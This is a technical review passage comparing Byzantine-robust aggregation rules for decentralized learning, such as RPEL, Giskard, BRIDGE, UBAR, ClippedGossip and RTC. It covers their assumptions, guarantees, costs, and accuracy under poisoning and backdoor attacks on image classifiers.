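The two-castle result is a weaker test of the theory, because 1/10 and 1/9 are too close for the difference to matter much. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image task, plain averaging on this graph did worse than the robust rules when the data were IID or differed mildly between nodes. With the most extreme split, it came second to RFA, which uses the geometric median. Plain averaging therefore seems to have an advantage only when nodes hold very different data and the graph is one on which filtering cuts off information from honest nodes.

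Someone who trusts the participants' software but not their labels could use plain gossip averaging unchanged, with Metropolis–Hastings weights, but a single participant who modifies the app to send arbitrary models can defeat it. BRIDGE, IOS and ClippedGossip also run unchanged but may lose rare data. UBAR would be a poor choice here because its loss test assumes IID data. Peng and colleagues tested neither UBAR nor RTC.

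### Drawing new neighbours every round

On a fixed graph, attackers may sit around one honest node or beside the only link between two groups. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* takes this option away by having nodes choose new neighbours at random in every round. Its algorithm, RPEL (robust pull-based epidemic learning), works as follows:

1. Each honest node takes a gradient step with momentum.
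2. It picks $s$ other nodes at random and requests their models.
3. It applies a robust rule to these models and its own, assuming that at most $\hat b$ of the $s+1$ are Byzantine.

Nodes accept only the models they request. Otherwise, a Byzantine node could send its model to every honest node in every round.

If $b$ of the $n$ nodes are Byzantine, the probability of drawing exactly $k$ of them is

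$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{s-k}}{\binom{n-1}{s}}$$

In one of the paper's tests, $n = 100$, $b = 10$ and $s = 15$. An honest node draws about 1.5 attackers on average, but the rule has to withstand the unluckiest draw of the whole training run. With 90 honest nodes and 200 rounds, there are 18,000 draws:

| Attackers drawn | Probability in one draw | Expected number in 18,000 draws |
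|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.0066 | 119 |
| 6 or more | 0.00066 | 12 |
| 7 or more | 0.000041 | 0.7 |
| 8 or more | 0.0000015 | 0.03 |

Eight attackers would make up half of the 16 models, and the probability that any node ever draws that many is below 3%, so the researchers set $\hat b = 7$.

For large networks, they use the bound

$$P(\text{at least } \hat b) \le e^{-s D}, \qquad D = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

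with $\alpha = \hat b/s$ and $\beta = b/(n-1)$. The probability falls exponentially with $s$, while the number of draws grows only in proportion to the number of honest nodes. So $s$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the network's size. For small networks the bound is too loose to use. It puts the chance of drawing eight or more attackers in the example at 0.00016, over 100 times the true value, and multiplying by 18,000 draws gives a number above 1.

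The researchers therefore choose $s$ and $\hat b$ by simulating the draws. In their simulation of 100,000 nodes, 10,000 of them Byzantine, 30 peers per node gave an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. The formula for $P(k)$ gives about a 6% chance that some node loses its honest majority at least once, so a cautious operator would choose a few more peers. If the attackers could choose their places on a fixed graph, all 10,000 might connect to the same node, which would then need more than 20,000 neighbours for an honest majority.

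With 100 nodes and $s = 15$, a round takes 1,500 model transfers, compared with 9,900 if every node sends its model to every other node. With 100,000 nodes and $s = 30$, it takes 3 million instead of about 10 billion.

### What random draws guarantee

RPEL's theorem allows nonconvex losses and non-IID data. With high probability over the draws, the average squared gradient at each honest node's models falls to a remainder of order

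$$\frac{\hat b + 1}{s + 1}\,\zeta^2$$

For large enough $s$, the share $\hat b/(s+1)$ is of the same order as $b/n$, and the remainder then matches the best possible order for learning with a server.

However, this theorem needs more than an honest majority in every draw. Its proof requires a rule whose coefficient $\nu$, the limit on its squared error relative to the variance of the honest models, is below 1/6. Suppose nine of 16 models are 0 and seven are 1. If the zeros are the honest models, their variance is 0, so the rule must return 0. If instead the ones and two of the zeros are honest, their mean is 7/9 and their variance is 14/81, so the squared error of returning 0 is 3.5 times the variance. Therefore, no rule can have a $\nu$ below 3.5 with seven attackers among 16. The same calculation shows that $\nu < 1/6$ requires fewer than one-eighth of the models in every draw to be Byzantine.

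The theorem covers none of the main experiments, where the share was between 0.375 and 0.44. For 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them Byzantine, the exponential bound would require each node to contact about 6,600 peers to keep the share below one-eighth with 99% probability. This is many more than 30 peers, though still far fewer than the whole network.

The researchers also say that RPEL withstands attackers who change identity between rounds, which Karimireddy and colleagues had argued is impossible. But RPEL's proof keeps the set of honest nodes fixed, so it does not support the researchers' claim.

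### Random peers against fixed graphs

The tests used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. On MNIST, RPEL reached very high accuracy under sign-flipping, IPM and ALIE, with 10 attackers among 100 nodes and with 6 among 30. On CIFAR-10, with 20 nodes and three attackers, drawing six peers gave close to 75% accuracy, about the same as contacting all 19. The data in the main CIFAR-10 test were nearly IID, but RPEL remained robust in further tests with more varied data.

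To compare the methods with equal communication, the researchers ran CS+, GTS and ClippedGossip with its adaptive radius on random fixed graphs with $ns/2$ links, each carrying a model in both directions. Under the ALIE and dissensus attacks, RPEL did better, especially when $s$ was small, and its least accurate honest node was consistently more accurate than theirs.

Part of this lead may come from the settings. The researchers gave the fixed-graph rules the same $\hat b$ as RPEL, which allows for the unluckiest draw in any round. On a fixed random graph, each node draws its neighbours only once, so with 100 nodes and 15 neighbours each, there would be 90 draws instead of 18,000, and $\hat b = 5$ would usually be enough. At $\hat b = 7$, CS+ sets its threshold at the 14th-largest of 15 distances, so it clips nearly everything. The random graphs also may not have met the connectivity conditions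 of these methods.

RPEL needs a network in which any node can reach any other about equally easily, such as the internet, so it does not suit robots that can communicate only with those nearby. It also assumes synchronized rounds, because Byzantine nodes could otherwise slow training by delaying their responses.

The trimmed mean used in learning with a server meets the condition of RPEL's theorem without modification when attackers are rare enough, and mixing the models first lets it do so in more cases. BRIDGE's version doesn't meet the condition because it always keeps the node's own value. If a node holds 1 and all the others hold 0, the theorem requires the result to be 0, but BRIDGE's result isn't. ClippedGossip and RTC don't meet the condition either. Both can still run on randomly drawn models, but their own theorems no longer apply, since node $i$ may draw $j$ in a round when $j$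 doesn't draw $i$. UBAR can also run on randomly drawn models, but it still needs IID data.

### Counting votes on hidden values

All these rules expose each node's model to other nodes, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model or its gradient. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) hides the models with secure multiparty computation, in which several machines compute a result from inputs that none of them can see.

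The basic tool is secret sharing. A node hides a number as the constant term of a random polynomial of degree $t$ and gives each member of a committee one point on the curve. Any $t+1$ members can recover the number by combining their points, but $t$ members learn nothing about it. Members can add two hidden numbers by adding their points, so sums take little work. Sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes much more work, and computing a trimmed mean or median in the usual way requires many of these operations.

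Giskard finds the median of each parameter over the whole network by binary search, so that the committees only have to count. All nodes know that the values lie between $-u$ and $u$. In each step, they do the following:

1. Each node compares its own value with a public number, the pivot, which starts at 0. It secret-shares a 1 if its value is at most the pivot and a 0 otherwise.
2. Its committee checks that the hidden number $v$ is 0 or 1 by computing $v(1-v)$, which must be 0. It replaces any invalid number with 0.
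3. The committees add up the valid numbers and pass the hidden sums up a tree to a root committee.
4. The root committee adds random noise, reveals the total and halves the search interval. If more than half of the nodes reported a 1, the search continues below the pivot, otherwise above it.

The nodes repeat this until the interval is short enough, then all take its midpoint as their new value. A Byzantine node can lie in every step, but each lie changes the count by at most one.

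In the running example, the honest values are 0.40, 0.48, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.61, and the search moves down when at least four of the six nodes report a 1. Ignoring the noise, at most two honest nodes report a 1 at any pivot below 0.50, so the search moves up even if the attacker also reports a 1. At any pivot of 0.55 or above, at least four honest nodes report a 1, so the search moves down. The result therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.55, up to the precision of the search, whatever the attacker reports.

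### How many attackers Giskard tolerates

The median tolerates any minority of attackers, but the cryptography requires that fewer than a quarter of each committee's members be corrupt. Giskard draws the committees at random from a shared seed and makes them large enough that each is very likely to meet this limit. It assumes that the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt before training, because an attacker who could choose later would take over the root committee.

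Without noise, the result for each parameter differs from the honest mean by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f}}$$

honest standard deviations, plus half the search precision, where $f$ is the number of attackers. With 10 attackers among 100 nodes, this is 1.5 standard deviations. The bound does not shrink to zero without attackers, because the median and the mean of honest values can differ.

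The median kept honest nodes' models apart on the two-castle graph, but Giskard's median cannot, because every node receives the same result. The committees in effect simulate a server, so the neighbour graph no longer matters.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the revealed counts depend little on any one participant, but it also makes the search less exact. The digit classifier has 7,840 parameters and trains for 200 rounds, with ten steps per search. At a fairly loose privacy level of $\varepsilon \approx 7.8$, the paper's 99% bound on the largest counting error is about 18,500 nodes, which exceeds the size of a 10,000-node network. This bound covers the worst of nearly 16 million counts, and most errors are far smaller, but the proven tolerance applies only to very large networks or weak privacy.

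### Accuracy and cost

Touat and colleagues tested the rule's accuracy without encryption on 100 nodes, 25 of them attackers, which is slightly more than the protocol allows. The attackers could see all honest updates, which Giskard would hide from them. The comparison included CAF, a filter that repeatedly reweights the updates according to how they vary together. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in percent, with IPM before the slash and ALIE after it.

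| Data | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very different data | 18 / 84 | 47 / 76 | 97 / 98 |
| MNIST, moderately different data | 96 / 98 | 97 / 97 | 99 / 99 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately different data | 21 / 31 | 26 / 27 | 59 / 67 |
| CIFAR-10, nearly IID data | 57 / 48 | 48 / 43 | 70 / 70 |

The median performs about as well as the trimmed mean, except under inner product manipulation (IPM) attacks when data differs greatly between nodes. CAF performs better than both throughout, but it requires too much computation on encrypted values.

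Giskard did better when the comparison included privacy. Without secure computation, each node must add noise to its own update before sending it, which spreads out the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to detect. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, with 11,850 nodes and 24% attackers, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy under IPM at $\varepsilon = 100$, while CAF with noise added by each node reached 16.0%. But an $\varepsilon$ of 100 is very weak privacy, and this test also ran without encryption.

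Giskard currently requires too much communication to be practical for training. With 10% attackers, computing the median of a single parameter requires the busiest node to send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 nodes and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. By the paper's formula, this traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so in one training round of the small digit classifier on 1,000 nodes, the busiest node would send and receive about 3 million GB.

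Giskard still puts far less traffic on the busiest node than earlier designs in which one committee handles every node's input. In a network of a million nodes, it reduces that traffic by a factor of 722 with 1% attackers, but only by about 14 with 20% attackers, because the committees must be much larger.

Of the earlier rules, only the coordinate-wise median carries over to hidden models, and only when computed by a binary search over the whole network. Touat and colleagues consider Krum and the directly computed trimmed mean unsuitable because they require sorting and selection. ClippedGossip and RTC would need distances between hidden models, and RTC would also have to rank them. UBAR is the hardest to adapt because the nodes would have to run every hidden model on private data without revealing the model or the data.

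## The four rules side by side: inputs, assumptions and test results

BRIDGE, UBAR, ClippedGossip and RTC all replace the same weighted average. In all four, a node sends its model to each neighbour once per round, as in plain averaging. They differ in what a node must know beforehand and in what has been proved about them. In the table, BRIDGE means the trimmed-mean version, $n$ is the number of neighbours and $d$ the number of parameters.

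| | BRIDGE | UBAR | ClippedGossip | RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | $b$, an upper limit on Byzantine nodes | $\rho_i$, the honest share of the node's neighbours | the oracle radius, or $\delta_{max}$ for the adaptive radius | $\delta_{max}$ |
| Graph | at least $2b+1$ neighbours per node; a source component of $b+1$ nodes in every reduced graph | connected honest subgraph | connected honest subgraph; $\delta_{max}$ at most of order $\gamma^2$ | as for ClippedGossip |
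| Data | IID | IID | non-IID with bounded heterogeneity | non-IID with bounded heterogeneity |
| Loss | strongly convex, or nonconvex with a start near a good solution | no theorem; tested on neural networks | smooth, may be nonconvex | smooth, may be nonconvex |
| Proven guarantee | honest models end near the best one | none for training | average squared gradient falls to order $\delta_{max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$ (oracle radius only) | same order, but the paper omits the proof |
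| Computation per round | order $nd$ | order $nd$, including the loss tests | order $nd$ | order $nd$ |

The last row leaves out the batch size because Guo and colleagues count one loss evaluation as order $d$. With 256 images per batch, computing a loss takes hundreds of times as many operations as measuring a distance. But a graphics card does most of this work in parallel, and in their timings UBAR took only 28% longer than BRIDGE to combine the models.

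Published comparisons of these requirements are not always reliable. Guo and colleagues call the honest subgraph "fully connected" when some path joins any two honest nodes. Minghong Fang and colleagues list UBAR among the methods that need a direct link between every pair of nodes, probably because of this wording. They also list ClippedGossip as needing no knowledge of the attackers, while Yang and Ghaderi object that its radius requires knowing exactly who is honest. These claims refer to different versions of ClippedGossip. Minghong Fang and colleagues describe a version that shortens each received model to at most the length of the node's own. That version needs no estimate, but the proof is for the version Yang and Ghaderi criticize.

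UBAR's $\rho_i$ is a share that each node can set for itself, while $b$ and $\delta_{max}$ are single values for the whole network and affect nodes with few neighbours most. In their experiments, Yang and Ghaderi give every link the weight $1/(d_{max}+1)$, where $d_{max}$ is the highest degree in the network. If $d_{max} = 20$ and $\delta_{max} = 0.2$, every node running RTC discards four models, which is a fifth of what the best-connected node receives but half of what a node with eight neighbours receives. BRIDGE with $b = 4$ would not run on the node with eight neighbours, since it needs at least nine.

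### One round on the running example

With one attacker among five neighbours, the correct inputs are $b = 1$, $\rho_i = 0.8$ and $\delta_{max} = 1/6$. ClippedGossip uses the oracle radius here. Without an attacker, honest averaging moves the node from 0.50 to 0.507.

| Rule | Crude attack (9.0) | Hidden attack (0.41) | Range over all possible messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 0.535 | 0.485 | 0.483 to 0.535 |
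| UBAR | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.513 to 0.540 |
| ClippedGossip | 0.533 | 0.492 | 0.480 to 0.533 |
| RTC | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.470 to 0.507 |

UBAR's range is the narrowest but does not contain 0.507. The loss on the node's batch is lowest at 0.6, so UBAR moves the node toward 0.6 whatever the attacker does. If the loss were lowest at 0.44 instead, UBAR's result would be 0.470 with the same messages under the crude attack. The other three results would not change, because those rules do not use the loss.

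The rules can't be ranked from one step on one number. RTC looks perfect in one column only because the attacker is the farthest neighbour, and worst in the other only because the attacker is not. In a model with thousands of parameters, an attacker also has more options, such as putting all of the damage into one coordinate.

### When the estimate is wrong

A node lets attackers in if it sets $b$ or $\delta_{max}$ too low. With UBAR, this happens if it sets $\rho_i$ too high, because $\rho_i$ is the share of neighbours assumed honest.

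If the neighbour that held 0.61 also turns Byzantine and both attackers send 9.0, the honest average becomes 0.488. If nobody attacks, the node has only its four honest neighbours and should end at 0.507. Under the weighted rules, it keeps the missing neighbour's weight for itself. The table shows where the node ends for different numbers of expected attackers. ClippedGossip uses its adaptive radius because the oracle radius is correct by definition.

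| Rule | Two attackers, one expected | Two attackers, two expected | No attacker, none expected | No attacker, one expected | No attacker, two expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 2.633 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| UBAR | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| ClippedGossip | 1.645 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| RTC | 1.905 | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.488 | 0.503 |

Three of the rules fail here when there is one more attacker than expected. BRIDGE trims one attacker's 9.0 but includes the other's in its average. ClippedGossip counts one 9.0 among the nearby models from which it computes its radius. This raises the radius to 3.47, and both attackers can then pull the node that far. RTC removes one attacker, but the other raises the radius so much that the clipping that follows has no effect.

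UBAR rejects 9.0 because its loss is huge. The node's estimate of the number of attackers still matters when attackers choose values that pass the loss test. If both send 0.69, their loss on the node's batch is 0.0081, slightly below the node's own 0.01. With an estimate of one attacker, the node keeps the four nearest models, one of them malicious, and moves to 0.560. With an estimate of two, it keeps three and moves to 0.525. In one dimension, attackers are limited to the narrow range between 0.50 and 0.70, because other values fail the loss test. With thousands of parameters, many harmful models could match the node's loss on a single batch, including models with a backdoor.

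Expecting too many attackers does less visible damage. RTC even ends closer to 0.507 when it expects two attackers than when it expects one, but only by luck, because the two honest values it discards lie on opposite sides of the node. How much the node still learns is more informative. With $b = 2$ and four neighbours, BRIDGE has no neighbour values left to average, so the node trains alone. ClippedGossip's adaptive radius shrinks from 0.065 to 0.022, and the node barely moves. If a node running UBAR follows the advice to assume a single honest neighbour when in doubt, it considers only the model at 0.48. Although that model has a higher loss than the node's own, it is the only candidate, so the node moves to 0.490, away from its own optimum.

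Experiments with real training show both errors, although they were not designed to test for them. On Fashion-MNIST without attackers, Minghong Fang and colleagues found a test error of 0.16 for plain averaging and 0.25 for the trimmed mean. They write that the trimmed mean removes as many values at each end as a node has malicious neighbours. Here it would remove nothing and nearly match plain averaging, so they probably kept the setting meant for 20% attackers. If so, trimming raised the test error by nine percentage points when there were no attackers.

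In another test on MNIST, each node had a 20% chance of dropping out in any round. Under an attack with random vectors, UBAR's error rose from 0.14 to 0.90 and the trimmed mean's from 0.11 to 0.90, while ClippedGossip's rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. A likely reason is that dropouts change the share of received models that come from attackers. Suppose a node has seven honest and three Byzantine neighbours and always discards 30% of the models it receives, rounded up. In about 1.7% of rounds, or about 34 of the 2,000 training rounds, so many honest neighbours would be missing that the node would keep at least one attacker's model. UBAR's loss test should still reject random vectors, so other causes may contribute to its error.

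Donev (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, measured how much accuracy is lost by clipping too tightly. The thesis tests a rule related to ClippedGossip that caps the length of the vector each neighbour sends at a fixed value. Sixteen nodes trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and each sent a different third of its model to each of its three neighbours. Without attackers, clipping lowered accuracy from 73% to 57% on IID data and from 63% to 44% on non-IID data. When three nodes trained on randomly changed labels, accuracy on IID data was 10% without clipping and 54% with it. A threshold that adapted to recent updates lowered accuracy just as much without attackers. The thesis includes no run in which the nodes train alone, so its results don't rule out that the clipped nodes learned little from one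 another.

Which error is worse depends on the network. A cautious estimate is sensible when a node has many neighbours with similar data, because it loses little by discarding two honest models, but on a graph like the dumbbell the same estimate cuts the network in two.

### How the older rules did in other authors' tests

The BALANCE paper also tests UBAR, ClippedGossip and the trimmed mean. Its trimmed mean is close to BRIDGE, but each node gives half of the weight to its own model, while BRIDGE gives a node's own value the same weight as each surviving neighbour's. The table shows the highest test error among the honest nodes on MNIST, with four of the 20 nodes Byzantine. The figure before the slash is for nodes with 80% of their images from one digit, and the figure after it is for nodes with images of only three digits.

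| Attack | Trimmed mean | UBAR | ClippedGossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.14 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Wrong labels | 0.12 / 0.62 | 0.14 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| Training on noise images | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.23 |
| Random vectors | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.52 | 0.11 / 0.21 |
| Krum attack | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.14 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Trim attack | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.14 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
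| Backdoor | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.15 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.33 |
| Adaptive attack on BALANCE | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

Minghong Fang and others designed the Krum and Trim attacks in 2020 to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean. With the milder split, UBAR's error was close to 0.14 under every attack but one. Plain averaging without an attack had an error four points lower. On a dataset of smartphone movements, which differ naturally from user to user, UBAR's error was between 0.06 and 0.12 and ClippedGossip's was between 0.05 and 0.32.

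With the milder split on MNIST, ClippedGossip fails completely under the Krum, Trim and adaptive attacks, where it does no better than undefended averaging (errors of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.90). Under the other attacks, it comes within one point of plain averaging without attackers. With three digits per node, those other attacks raise its error to between 0.18 and 0.33. The complete failures could come from a weakness of clipping or of the version tested. The rule that Minghong Fang and colleagues describe limits the length of a received model instead of its distance from the node's own model. An attacker could then send the node's own model with every sign reversed, and the node would not shorten it. If two of ten neighbours did this and the rest agreed with the node, its model would shrink by 20% in one round. The paper describes the rule again in its list of competing methods, but too generally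 to show which version the experiments used. Its results are therefore weak evidence against ClippedGossip as He and colleagues defined it.

The same researchers also had each node pick one of six robust rules at random, either once or in every round. This made the network more vulnerable than when all nodes used the same rule, so mixing rules this way does not remove the need to choose a good one.

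Sun and colleagues tested BRIDGE-M, the version that uses the median, against DFL-Dual, with six of the ten nodes Byzantine. Without attackers, a convolutional network reached 95.4% accuracy on MNIST. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, it reached 50.3% with BRIDGE-M and 26.1% with their undefended method. Under the Krum attack, it reached 26.1% with BRIDGE-M and 71.1% with the undefended method. This is expected when attackers outnumber honest nodes, because they can then fully determine the median, while an average still includes the honest minority. The experiment shows that BRIDGE-M fails outside the conditions it was designed for, but gives little evidence of how it performs within them.

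In *Supplementary Material for CVPR’2024 Paper*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that a backdoor version of ALIE hardly lowered BRIDGE-M's ordinary accuracy on MNIST. The backdoor worked on 5.6% of marked images with the convolutional network, 81.3% with a fully connected one and 99.3% with a linear classifier. A test with a single architecture could therefore make the rule look safe or useless, depending on which architecture was used.

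BRIDGE-M's reported accuracies are identical under two different attacks: 22.17% on MNIST, 28.23% on Fashion-MNIST and 15.70% on CIFAR-10. One attack poisons the training data to maximize the loss, and the other spreads a backdoor over several attackers. One set of figures is probably a copying error, more likely the backdoor set, because the other two MNIST models kept about 90% accuracy under that attack.

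Neither comparison includes RTC.

### Why the papers rank the rules differently

UBAR wins in its authors' tests and comes last in RTC's. ClippedGossip leads in its authors' tests and trails RTC in theirs. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Tests of | Network | Byzantine nodes | Data | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 30 honest nodes, about 12 honest neighbours each | 10% to 50% | IID | worst honest node |
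| ClippedGossip | 9 or 10 honest nodes with few links each | 2 | non-IID | average of the models, in the dumbbell tests |
| RTC | 30 nodes, about 14 neighbours each | 5 or 10 | one or two digits per node | not specified |
| BALANCE | 20 nodes, 10 neighbours each | 4 | mostly one class per node | worst honest node |
| DFL-Dual | 10 nodes | 6 | mostly one class per node | average |

Most of UBAR's fall comes from the data split, and the clearest evidence is from runs without attackers. With IID data, Guo and colleagues found that UBAR learned slightly faster than plain averaging and ended with a slightly better model. They argue that this is because UBAR leaves out some poor models that averaging includes. In the BALANCE tests without attackers, UBAR's error was four points higher than plain averaging's with the milder split and 32 points higher with three digits per node.

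The large jump between these two splits probably occurs because only one of them gives each node images of every digit. When 80% of a node's 3,000 images show one digit, the node still has about 67 images of each of the others, so a neighbour's model that classifies those digits well lowers the loss at least slightly. If a node has only three digits, its loss doesn't measure how well a neighbour's model classifies the other seven. RTC's tests are harsher still, with one or two digits per node, so UBAR's accuracy of less than 40% there is unsurprising and does not contradict its success on IID data.

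The ClippedGossip paper tests its rule on graphs with few links, where discarding an honest neighbour does the most harm. The RTC paper uses denser random graphs, which favour a rule that removes suspicious models.

Test accuracy can be reported as the average over nodes, the worst node's accuracy, or the accuracy of a single model made by averaging all the nodes' models. If 19 nodes reach 95% and one is stuck at 10%, the average is about 91% and the worst is 10%. The averaged model can be less accurate than every node's own model. This happened on the dumbbell graph with IID data, where each clique had a good model but the average of all the models was poor. A rule that protects each node but leaves the nodes in disagreement will score well on the first two measures and badly on the third.

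Yang and Ghaderi report neither ClippedGossip's radius nor UBAR's $\rho_i$, so RTC's lead over both rules could shrink with better settings. The weight a node gives its own model also affects the results. In the BALANCE tests, raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the trimmed mean's error under the Trim attack from 0.80 to 0.43, which was still worse than the 0.29 error of nodes that trained alone. When the researchers instead put each node's own model into the set to be aggregated, UBAR's error without attackers rose from 0.14 to 0.25.

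Two of the three attacks in RTC's tests, IPM and dissensus, push a node in the same direction, away from its honest neighbours, according to the formulas that Yang and Ghaderi give. The pushes differ only in length, because dissensus divides the push by the total weight of the node's Byzantine neighbours. With a Byzantine weight of 0.2 and the same strength setting, a dissensus message lies five times as far from the node as an IPM message. RTC's large leads under these two attacks are therefore closer to one finding at two strengths than to two independent findings.

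ALIE, in contrast, was mild in those tests. The formula for its strength, applied to the whole network, gives a shift of 0.15 standard deviations with five attackers and 0.52 with ten. Baruch and colleagues used a full standard deviation when they defeated the trimmed mean and Krum. Non-IID data makes each standard deviation larger, so the attack may still have done some harm.

In the BALANCE tests, changing only the attack could change a rule's error a great deal. On MNIST with the milder split, ClippedGossip had the lowest error of the three older rules under ALIE, at 0.10, compared with 0.14 for UBAR and 0.16 for the trimmed mean. Its error rose to 0.91 under dissensus, the highest of the three, while the trimmed mean had 0.86 and UBAR 0.23.
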